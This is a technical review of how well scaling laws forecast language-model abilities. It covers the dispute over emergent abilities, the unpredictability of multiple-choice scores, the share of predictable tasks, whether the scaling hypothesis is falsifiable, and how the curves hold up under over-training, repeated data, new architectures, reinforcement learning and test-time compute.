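Under the re-fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute. If the loss on answer tokens followed the same rule and had no floor, the first two halvings in the table would take 2,400 times the compute and leave the success rate on long answers at 5%. The next two would raise it to 47%. The early progress would also be hard to detect, because a model with the 0.2% success rate would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

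A forecaster who knew ℓ for a future model could calculate the jump in advance, but the calculation magnifies any error in ℓ. The original constants and the re-fit give values for Chinchilla's loss that differ by about 0.05 nats. An error of that size in the loss on answer tokens would make a low success rate on 30-token answers wrong by a factor of about 4.5. Real tokens are also not independent, since one early error can make everything after it wrong.

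### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed close to the level of random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rose well above that level. GPT-3 began to do three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP. The threshold therefore differs between model families, and Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower it.

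Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. PaLM then beat chance with roughly five times the compute of those models and without the suggested redesign, so a forecast extrapolated from the earlier results would have been wrong.

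Some techniques also help only above a certain model scale. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only if it had been trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow instructions improved the larger models' performance on new tasks but worsened that of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A laboratory that tested either technique only on small models would have dropped it.

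Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Their model generalizes the calculation above, with per-token loss falling as a power of the number of parameters. They argued that steady improvement can look sudden when the score gives no partial credit, when the test has too few questions to register low success rates, or when researchers have tested too few large models.

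They checked this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public. The models improved abruptly with size when their answers were scored as right or wrong, but steadily when the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens one would have to change to correct them. More test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. These results fit the explanation well, although four sizes between 350 million and 175 billion parameters leave wide gaps in which the curve's shape is largely unknown.

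They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two ways of scoring, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The strength of this evidence depends on how common those two scores are in BIG-Bench as a whole. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers, replacing the all-or-nothing grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from certainty on the right option. The jumps disappeared. Finally, they deliberately produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh score. This proves that a harsh score can create a jump, but not that it created every jump on record.

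Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers was falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. They still thought that the way tasks are scored was an incomplete explanation of emergence, partly because it did not let them predict the scale at which a score would start to rise.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li says the reply gives no method for predicting which scores will jump or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic says that some jumps persist even in one-step tasks and with continuous scores. Wei answers in the same article that, for a task like arithmetic, only the right answer matters.

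Wei's answer is persuasive for many practical tasks. A program with one wrong character may not run, and then its user gains nothing from the correct characters. For that user, the rise from 5% to 47% in the table is a real change in what the model can do, whatever happened to the loss. But someone who can easily check answers benefits earlier, because at a 5% success rate, 14 attempts give about an even chance of at least one correct answer. The score a forecaster should predict therefore depends on how the model will be used. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats it as an open question whether an ability that appears suddenly on one score and gradually on another should count as emergent.

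Some jumps may have nothing to do with scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that every jump is a mirage, but theory predicts the threshold in this case. A forecaster can anticipate even a sudden jump if something other than the previous scores indicates when it will come. The standard loss formula would not help here, since it counts parameters and ignores the number of layers.

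### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, even though each answer is a single step and errors cannot compound over many tokens. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps of scoring, using twelve well-known benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

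Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this probability rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides this probability by the total probability of the listed options, after which only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The last step takes the most probable option as the model's answer, which weakened the correlation further.

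The wrong options make multiple-choice accuracy hard to forecast. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has the remaining 0.6. A forecast of the correct option's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will choose it. As compute grows, the wrong options usually gain probability along with the right one, presumably because a better model has learned what a plausible answer looks like. A model can therefore give the correct answer more probability than before and still switch from choosing it to choosing a wrong one.

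The Brier score did not restore the lost relation, because it also depends on the incorrect answer choices. A year earlier, Rylan Schaeffer had been among those who advised using continuous scores. This result qualifies that advice, because a continuous score can remove a jump without making performance easy to predict.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because probability that moves from one wrong option to another can change the model's choice without any compensating change elsewhere. However, they measured correlations on single questions, not the error of forecasts. They also cite a study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which reported clearer trends after averaging dozens of benchmarks. They propose forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. That would be difficult, since for a given probability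 on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) asked how common predictable tasks are. They took the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study and plotted the models' scores on each task against their loss on a separate body of text, the validation text. They counted a task as predictable if the plot was close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss. Eighteen of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable.

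| Behaviour as loss falls | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable improvement | 18 | HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation of a description |
| No trend | 9 | MathQA, mathematical word problems |
| Improvement with much scatter | 7 | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage |
| Changes of direction | 6 | CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning |
| Decline | 4 | Reading comprehension from the American law school entrance test |
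| Late, sudden improvement | 2 | PubMedQA, questions about medical research |

Changing the validation text could reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, which consists of web pages, but the C4 models seemed better when loss was measured on computer code. No rule determines which validation text to use, so the horizontal axis of a loss-to-task curve is not fixed.

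They then compared ten of the tasks with results from a second research project, and three behaved differently. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first project, which offered fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the second. MMLU scores improved in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and noise. BoolQ scores showed no visible trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

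If a task can lose its trend merely because the models are too alike, as the BoolQ result suggests, then the 39% applies only to these 46 tasks and this set of models. It is not a general rate at which abilities are predictable. Some of the nine trendless tasks may have been too hard for those models. Wei and colleagues list MMLU as an emergent ability, but here it is among the 18 predictable tasks.

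The figure also depends on what counts as close to a line, since Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots without a numerical threshold. In *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws?*, Robertson (2025) gave the same 46 plots to OpenAI's model o3 four times, using three different instructions and repeating one of them. In the four runs, o3 labelled 3, 23, 24 and 30 tasks as predictable. Robertson measured agreement on a scale where zero means that two sets of labels have nothing in common and perfect agreement is close to one. The original labels scored about 0.5 against the three more lenient runs, and the two runs with identical instructions scored only 0.73 against each other.

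Despite the title, the experiment measured how consistently one AI model reads charts. The only human judgments were the original study's labels. The lowest count deserves little weight because that run accepted two of the highly scattered plots and rejected 17 of the 18 clean ones. The task-by-task results are more useful. Every run agreed with the original study that 16 tasks were not predictable, and the three lenient runs also agreed with it that 14 were. The verdict on the remaining 16 depended on who was judging, so the predictable share could fairly be put anywhere from about 30% to 65%.

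Robertson recommends a numerical rule, such as requiring the curve to account for at least 90% of the variation in scores. That would make the labels repeatable, but it would not test extrapolation. A better rule would be to fit the curve to the smaller models and measure its error on the larger ones.

### Better ways to predict a score

Forecasters use loss to predict task scores because models with the same loss tend to have similar scores, even when they differ in size and amount of training text. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies that found this. The relation between scores and parameters or compute is noisier, so many forecasters first predict loss from compute, then predict the score from the loss. Meta used this method for Llama 3, but with the loss on the task's own answers, which avoids averaging over irrelevant text.

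The second step, predicting accuracy from loss, also has considerable error. Hu and colleagues, whose team includes the three researchers who wrote the 39% study, fitted S-shaped curves relating average validation loss to accuracy on 66 tasks. Even with the true loss supplied, their forecasts missed by 3.56 percentage points on average. A full two-step forecast would also include the error in the predicted loss.

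The team's alternative is a neural network that takes as input the model's loss on each of 256,000 tokens and the model's past scores on the task. The network's average error was 1.99 points. The table shows average errors in percentage points for some of the tasks, next to the error from always guessing the average score in the training data.

| Task | Guessing the average | Curve from loss to score | Neural network |
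|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

For MMLU and BoolQ, knowing the exact loss was hardly better than guessing the average. The network's advantage came mostly from the past scores. A version given no losses achieved about 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped curve. Adding the average loss to that version didn't help, but adding the separate token losses did. This supports the suspicion that averaging discards information needed to forecast task performance, since two models with the same average loss can be good at different things.

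The network did well on 13 tasks it had not seen in training and on models with up to 12 billion parameters. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve. But it needs scores from the first 20% of a run to predict the rest, which is at most a fivefold extrapolation in compute. Someone asking what a model with a thousand times more compute will be able to do has no such scores. The network also covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers.

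Observational scaling laws, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid new training runs. They infer a few hidden variables from the benchmark scores of existing models, relate those variables to compute, and use them to predict other scores. The method can draw on many model families, including ones whose developers never published a loss. But the models differ in many ways at once, so the fitted relation lacks the support from controlled experiments that ordinary scaling laws have. The relation could fail when a laboratory changes something that used to vary along with compute.

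For all its limits, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems remains a better example of prediction before the event.

### The scaling hypothesis and what could refute it

Some people expect larger models to gain new abilities, though they cannot forecast any particular score. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The essay proposes that intelligence needs little more than simple learning units and algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Small models with little data can rely on superficial patterns and memorised examples. On Gwern's account, these shortcuts fail on harder and richer problems, so a large network learns simpler and more general solutions.

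*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) gives another reason abilities might come late. A model first memorises a huge number of facts, because each noticeably reduces its loss. Reasoning helps predict the next token only occasionally, so it isn't worth learning until the easier gains have run out. This resembles the quantization model, with reasoning far down the list of useful skills, and explains how small further reductions in loss could matter a great deal.

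In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) object that claims of this kind cannot be tested. Their argument separates two hypotheses.

1. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on new text falls as a power of compute.
2. Measurements could contradict this, for example if loss stopped falling as compute grew, so the weak hypothesis is falsifiable.
3. By itself it is uninteresting, because people care about loss only for what it implies about abilities.
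4. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as loss falls, where emergence means a change that is both sharp and unpredictable.
5. A hypothesis that treats the changes as unpredictable does not say which abilities will appear or at what scale.
6. No result can therefore contradict it, so the strong hypothesis is not falsifiable.

The second premise needs a qualification, because the weak hypothesis is easy to refute only when someone fixes the constants and the range beforehand. A forecaster who may adjust the floor and the exponent after each new model can account for a good deal of flattening. The third premise is true of most outsiders but not of laboratories, which use the weak hypothesis to plan training runs.

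The conclusion about the strong hypothesis is sound as long as the hypothesis is as vague as its fourth and fifth premises make it. One success would confirm the claim that some larger model will have some new ability, but no number of failures could refute it, because the ability might always appear at the next scale. For example, Gwern's 2022 essay predicts that fully trained models of PaLM's size will have new capabilities, but adds that we may not find out what they are because so few people will have access.

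The objection does not apply to a forecast that names the task, the score and the scale. Suppose a laboratory predicts that a model trained by its current methods with 10^26 FLOP will answer at least 80% of a fixed set of questions correctly at the first attempt. One training run could prove the forecast wrong. The laboratory would also have to specify the test conditions in advance, such as the wording of the prompts and the use of tools. Otherwise it could blame a failure on the way the questions were asked.

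However, such a forecast tests a claim about one task. If the model scores 60%, a believer in the strong hypothesis can say that the ability needs more compute. If the model scores 85%, the ability was predictable, so it does not count as emergent under the fourth premise. No successful forecast can count in favor of the strong hypothesis as long as unpredictability is part of its definition. It would be better to drop that condition and judge the hypothesis by a series of precise forecasts. A long run of misses would be a good reason to stop relying on the hypothesis, though it would not logically refute it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions and choice of scores in advance.

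Gwern's essay includes later notes on how its predictions turned out, and they show how much precision matters. The most important mistake, according to Gwern, was predicting that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. The release of ChatGPT later that year changed their minds. That mistake was about companies, so it is not evidence for or against scaling. A prediction that scale would make image models resistant to deliberately misleading inputs was still unproven in 2025. Gwern judges others largely true, such as the decline of older methods for analysing tables of data. Few of the predictions named a score or an amount of compute, so an independent reader would find most of them hard to judge.

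### What a benchmark score measures

Even a precise, correct forecast of a score may not be a forecast of an ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that researchers do not yet know how to measure cognitive abilities in machines. People's results on different reasoning tests correlate strongly, which psychologists take as evidence that the tests measure something in common. Evolutionary theory also offers an account of why humans would have certain abilities. Apes that cooperate and compete benefit from working out what others know and want, so a test of that ability has a clear target.

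Language models have no such history, and the same tests may measure something else in them. Journalists have reported an IQ of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider these figures effectively meaningless, because the models' results lack the pattern of correlations that gives an IQ score its meaning in people. They do not conclude that the models lack intelligence, which could exist even without a valid test for it.

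Observational scaling laws provide some evidence, but not proof, that tests measure the same thing in models as they do in people. If a few hidden variables reproduce models' scores on many tests, those scores must be correlated across models. But larger models do better on most tests, so the correlations may reflect scale alone.

Advocates of scaling argue that lower loss brings real ability because a model has to compress text to predict it very well, and the best compression is a working model of whatever produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis and accept that it has some support. For instance, networks trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. Nobody has established that this happens generally, or that it happens more as loss falls.

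Fernando Diaz and Michael Madaio argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that a score reflects somebody's view of what a good answer is, and that different groups may judge the same output differently. As datasets and the number of users grow, models serve more communities whose values the score may not reflect. Scores could then rise while results get worse for some of these communities.

These doubts are more serious for a forecast when its claim goes further beyond what the test measures. Programming problems that are checked by running the code come close to measuring the work itself, at least for problems of that size. The time horizon is an attempt to extend this approach to longer tasks. Using an exam score as a measure of medical competence requires a further inference, because the exam was designed for people, and people who can answer its questions usually have other abilities that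 a doctor needs. A model may be able to answer the questions without having those other abilities, and a scaling curve for the exam score would look the same either way.

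## Whether scaling relations survive changes in training

Forecasters apply scaling laws to models that developers will train and use in new ways. The main changes so far are longer training, repeated text, new architectures, reinforcement learning and longer computation before an answer. Whether a curve survives such changes is a question about its invariance, and there are three grades of success:

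- Same constants: the formula predicts the new models with the values that researchers fitted to the old ones.
- Same form: the formula still fits, but at least one constant has a new value.
- Failed form: the formula does not fit the new models, whatever its constants.

If the constants hold, a forecaster can keep using the old curve. If only the form holds, someone has to train new small models. One new run may be enough when the whole curve has moved up or down, but detecting a change in the exponent takes several runs of different sizes. If the form fails, the old runs may not help in choosing a new formula.

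### Training far beyond the compute-optimal point

A small model costs less to run than a large one, so developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, even though this over-training wastes some training compute.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the standard formula in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

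L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

This version follows from the standard one if the exponents for parameters and data are equal, in which case η is half their shared value. M appears only inside the brackets, so over-training should raise the curve of reducible loss without changing its slope on logarithmic axes.

They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, and the slopes did stay about the same. They then fitted the formula to five runs with at most 411 million parameters. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, even though training that model took more than 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined.

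The formula also gives the effect of over-training on loss. With η at 0.178, the compute exponent from the re-fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, a model trained on 32 times the best number of tokens per parameter has 5.7 times fewer parameters than the best model of equal compute, but 20% more reducible loss. Removing that extra loss would take 2.7 times the compute.

How stable the relation looks depends on the version used. The formula with both C and M keeps the same constants, while a curve of loss against compute alone keeps its form but needs a new multiplier. *InfoLaw* (2026), which replaces the token count with a measure of the information in text of varying quality, found the same pattern. Constants fitted at a lower degree of over-training predicted the curve for a more over-trained series, and the two curves were nearly parallel.

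This success depends on varying M across the runs used for the fit. If every model has k tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal, the size and data penalties add up to (A + B·k^(−α))/N^α. The runs then determine the sum in the brackets but not A and B separately. Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and a laboratory moves from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter with the same compute. The reducible loss rises by 19% if the two penalties were equal at 20 tokens per parameter, but falls by 13% if the data penalty was three quarters of the total. Runs at 20 tokens per parameter fit both cases equally well, so they can't be used to predict which change will occur.

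Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested this problem with about 1,900 models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. Fits to more varied combinations of size and data predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. They also derived a minimum spread of tokens-per-parameter ratios, and 13 of 24 published designs fell short of it. Most of the 13 missed by a modest margin, which makes the division between the two penalties uncertain but not the whole fit useless.

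Over-training may also have a limit. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that the more training a model has already had, the less it gains from a second stage of training, for example after it is enlarged. The paper's formula implies that models with less initial training eventually overtake those with more, but the paper reports no clear evidence that the formula holds beyond that point, even at around 2,000 tokens per parameter. According to the paper, the formula will probably break down at extremely large token counts.

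### Repeating text when fresh text runs short

The standard formula treats every training token as new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tried to keep its form by replacing D with a smaller number of effective tokens:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes over them after the first, and R\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes over a text are then equivalent to one pass over a fresh text 3.7 times as long. Sixteen passes are equivalent to one pass over a fresh text 10.5 times as long, and this multiple never exceeds 16, however many passes are made.

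"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports results from more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some trained for as many as 1,500 passes over their data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens. A forecaster can therefore treat repeated text as almost new for a few passes.

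Under this formula, more repetition can stop helping but can never raise the loss. Real models, however, can overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that make them worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula greatly underestimates the loss of runs that overfit, such as those with 44 passes.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* counts every token in D, including repeats, and adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repetitions, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the best choice under the effective-token formula is 950 million parameters and seven passes, while under the study's fullest version of the penalty it is 2.2 billion parameters and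 three passes. The study trained both models, and the larger one finished with a loss about 0.09 nats lower.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides direct evidence that the older effective-token formula fails. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the data. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare, the model ended with a higher loss than a model of the same size that had seen the same text once. The effective-token formula cannot produce that result with any choice of constants. Its typical error over all their runs was 13%, against 3% for a formula with an added penalty.

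They also measured the value of repeated tokens by finding how much fresh text would give the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it had 300. The older formula, with its constant of 15, would put that point at 25 passes. Differences in text and training methods between the two studies may explain part of the difference, but a forecaster who relied on the older constant could greatly overestimate how much training the existing stock of text can support.

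The order in which text is repeated affects loss, as does the number of passes. When Chai and Xiong repeated one portion of the text several times before moving to the next, loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repetitions evenly. Their formula estimates that four passes, at 20 tokens per parameter, ordinarily raise loss by between 0.01 and 0.03. A law based only on parameters, tokens and passes therefore applies to one way of ordering the text.

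Some of the harm from repetition also comes from poorly chosen training settings. One such setting, weight decay, pulls parameters towards zero during training to discourage overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* found that making it ten times as strong as usual cut the coefficient of the repetition penalty by about 70%. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) adjusted both weight decay and the learning rate for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of passes. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling).

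With 100 million unique tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest predicted loss, 3.35 nats, at about 10^19 FLOP, and more compute then raised the loss. The new recipe reached 3.27 at the same compute and less than 3.20 at ten times as much. Plans fitted to small runs held up at as much as 12 times the compute. So whether more compute lowers or raises the loss beyond 10^19 FLOP depends on the recipe as well as on the shortage of text.

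The standard form has failed for heavy repetition, and researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes another formula, which keeps the predicted loss below that of an untrained model and predicts the lowest loss during training instead of the final one. The models in these recent studies are also very small, and the largest dataset in Baron and colleagues' main experiments had 400 million unique tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion in the worked example for Chinchilla.

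### New architectures and gains that grow with scale

Researchers often express the benefit of a new method as a multiple of compute. If an old method needs three times the compute of a new one to reach the same loss, the new method has a threefold gain. Forecasters use such figures to calculate effective compute, usually assuming that the gain is the same at every scale.

That assumption is correct if both methods have the same exponent, but otherwise the gain depends on scale. Suppose that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.07) with the old method and as C^(−0.09) with the new one. To reach the same loss, the old method needs compute proportional to the new method's compute raised to the power 0.09/0.07, or 1.29. The gain then grows as C^0.29, so each hundredfold increase in compute makes it 3.7 times as large.

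Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, as an example of a scale-dependent algorithm. The example uses invented numbers, a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. If the real gains were like these, a laboratory might drop the design after its small experiments, because a 10% gain is easy to mistake for noise.

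Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how gains change with scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29-fold at 2.5 nats, which takes more compute to reach. They estimate a gain of about 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

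Most other changes hardly affected the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they removed four later improvements from a modern transformer, including its activation function and its way of encoding each token's position. Most of the individual improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but all the changes together, including the move from LSTMs, gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

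Architectural changes mostly preserve the form of the scaling curve. Small improvements shift its height, but the move to transformers seems to have changed its exponent too, and a change in exponent matters more for a long forecast.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' way of dividing compute to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

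The estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation, to about 10^22 FLOP, from curves that start at 10^16 FLOP and networks with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap. For mixtures of experts, Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold gain from the literature and did not test how it changes with scale. Their experiments did not measure a case like Davidson's example.

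If gains depend on scale, the apparent speed of progress depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the gain over transformers is always twofold. Someone could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress when developers were only using more compute on an algorithm they already had.

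Davidson suggests a way to separate the two. A laboratory could train a model using its new methods and last year's compute, then work out how much compute the old methods would need to match the result. In another invented example, this gives a 2.5-fold gain, while measuring at the new, larger scale gives about 3.3-fold. The difference is modest because the training runs are only a year apart. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over such short intervals, but they do not publish the data that would settle it.

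### The S-shaped curve of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers usually measure the pass rate, which cannot exceed 100% and may level off much lower, so the formula for loss does not apply directly.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve instead:

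R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate near the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Well above C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). With B at 1.7, about the value they found in their longest run, each doubling of compute in that range removes nearly 70% of the remaining distance.

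To estimate the ceiling, they tried every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, together with 100 values of C_mid. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), because early training often departs from the curve. They treated differences below 0.02 as noise, because three separate runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of one another.

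For their main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run and put the ceiling on the pass rate at 0.645. An ordinary power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same data, put it at 1.0, and leaving out a little more of the early training changed that estimate to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 either way. They also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model and predicted its pass rate at 45,000 hours from the first 16,000.

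These are good short-range forecasts. But each forecast used data from the first part of the same run and extrapolated over less than a threefold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether small models can predict the curve of a larger one, which they leave for later work.

Changes to the recipe altered the constants considerably. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a higher ceiling and exceeded the smaller model's final pass rate with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute the smaller model had used. Some changes, such as larger batches, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

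Such trade-offs can make small experiments point to the wrong method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two methods start at a pass rate of 30% and have the same steepness of 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 55% and reaches its midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 65% and reaches its midpoint after 6,000. The first leads by 46% to 39% after 3,000 hours, but the second leads by 62% to 55% after 30,000. A laboratory that chose by pass rate at 3,000 hours would pick the worse method, but it could avoid this mistake by estimating both ceilings correctly.

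The form holds only for recipes that remain stable. Khatri and colleagues' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the model's answers grew so long that more than 10% of them were cut off during training.

Even when the training recipe is stable, the shape of the scaling curve is uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a line in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Both fitted the observed range almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Both also extrapolated well to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less well in coding and planning. They differ most at higher compute because only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, and most training runs end before that ceiling would become visible.

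### More computation at the time of use

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. A developer can improve their results by training them more or by letting them write more. Letting them write more does not change their parameters, so the loss law for the original training keeps the same constants. But a curve that relates training compute to task performance now also has to account for the computation used on each answer, and critics object that this changes what "scaling" means.

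Longer answers produced most of the gain in reasoning models, according to an argument made in October 2025. The argument starts from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, using 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need roughly 10,000 times the compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning helped even when answers stayed the same length, but it helped more by enabling the model to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer.

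The argument also concerns total training compute. At first, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total because it started from such a small share. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Once the two are equal, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Progress made while reinforcement learning used little compute would then be a poor guide to progress afterwards. Longer answers remain an alternative, but users pay for the extra length each time.

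Comparisons of public models cannot settle how much of the improvement came from each source. OpenAI's successive models may have differed in their original training, data and methods as well as in the amount of reinforcement learning, and the company removed the compute figures from its o1 charts.

There may be no single correct way to split the gain between training and length. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a base model gets 20% with short answers and 25% with long ones, and that after reinforcement learning it gets 30% with short answers and 70% with long ones. Length accounts for 40 of the 50 points gained if the training is added first, but only 5 if length is added first. A fair comparison would start from one base model, vary the training and the length separately, and report all the combinations. Khatri and colleagues did part of this when they raised the length limit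 from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. Early progress was slower and the ceiling was higher, so the constants of the training curve depend on the length limit.

The straight line for computation per answer also has a limited range. It rises by 60 percentage points over a hundredfold increase in computation, so extending it over another hundredfold increase would give an impossible score of 140%.

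Computation at the time of use can also go towards making several attempts at the same problem. A model with a fifth of the parameters of a larger one can make about five attempts with the computation the larger model needs for one. If the larger model succeeds 10% of the time and the smaller one 6%, five independent attempts by the smaller model include at least one success 27% of the time. This helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer.

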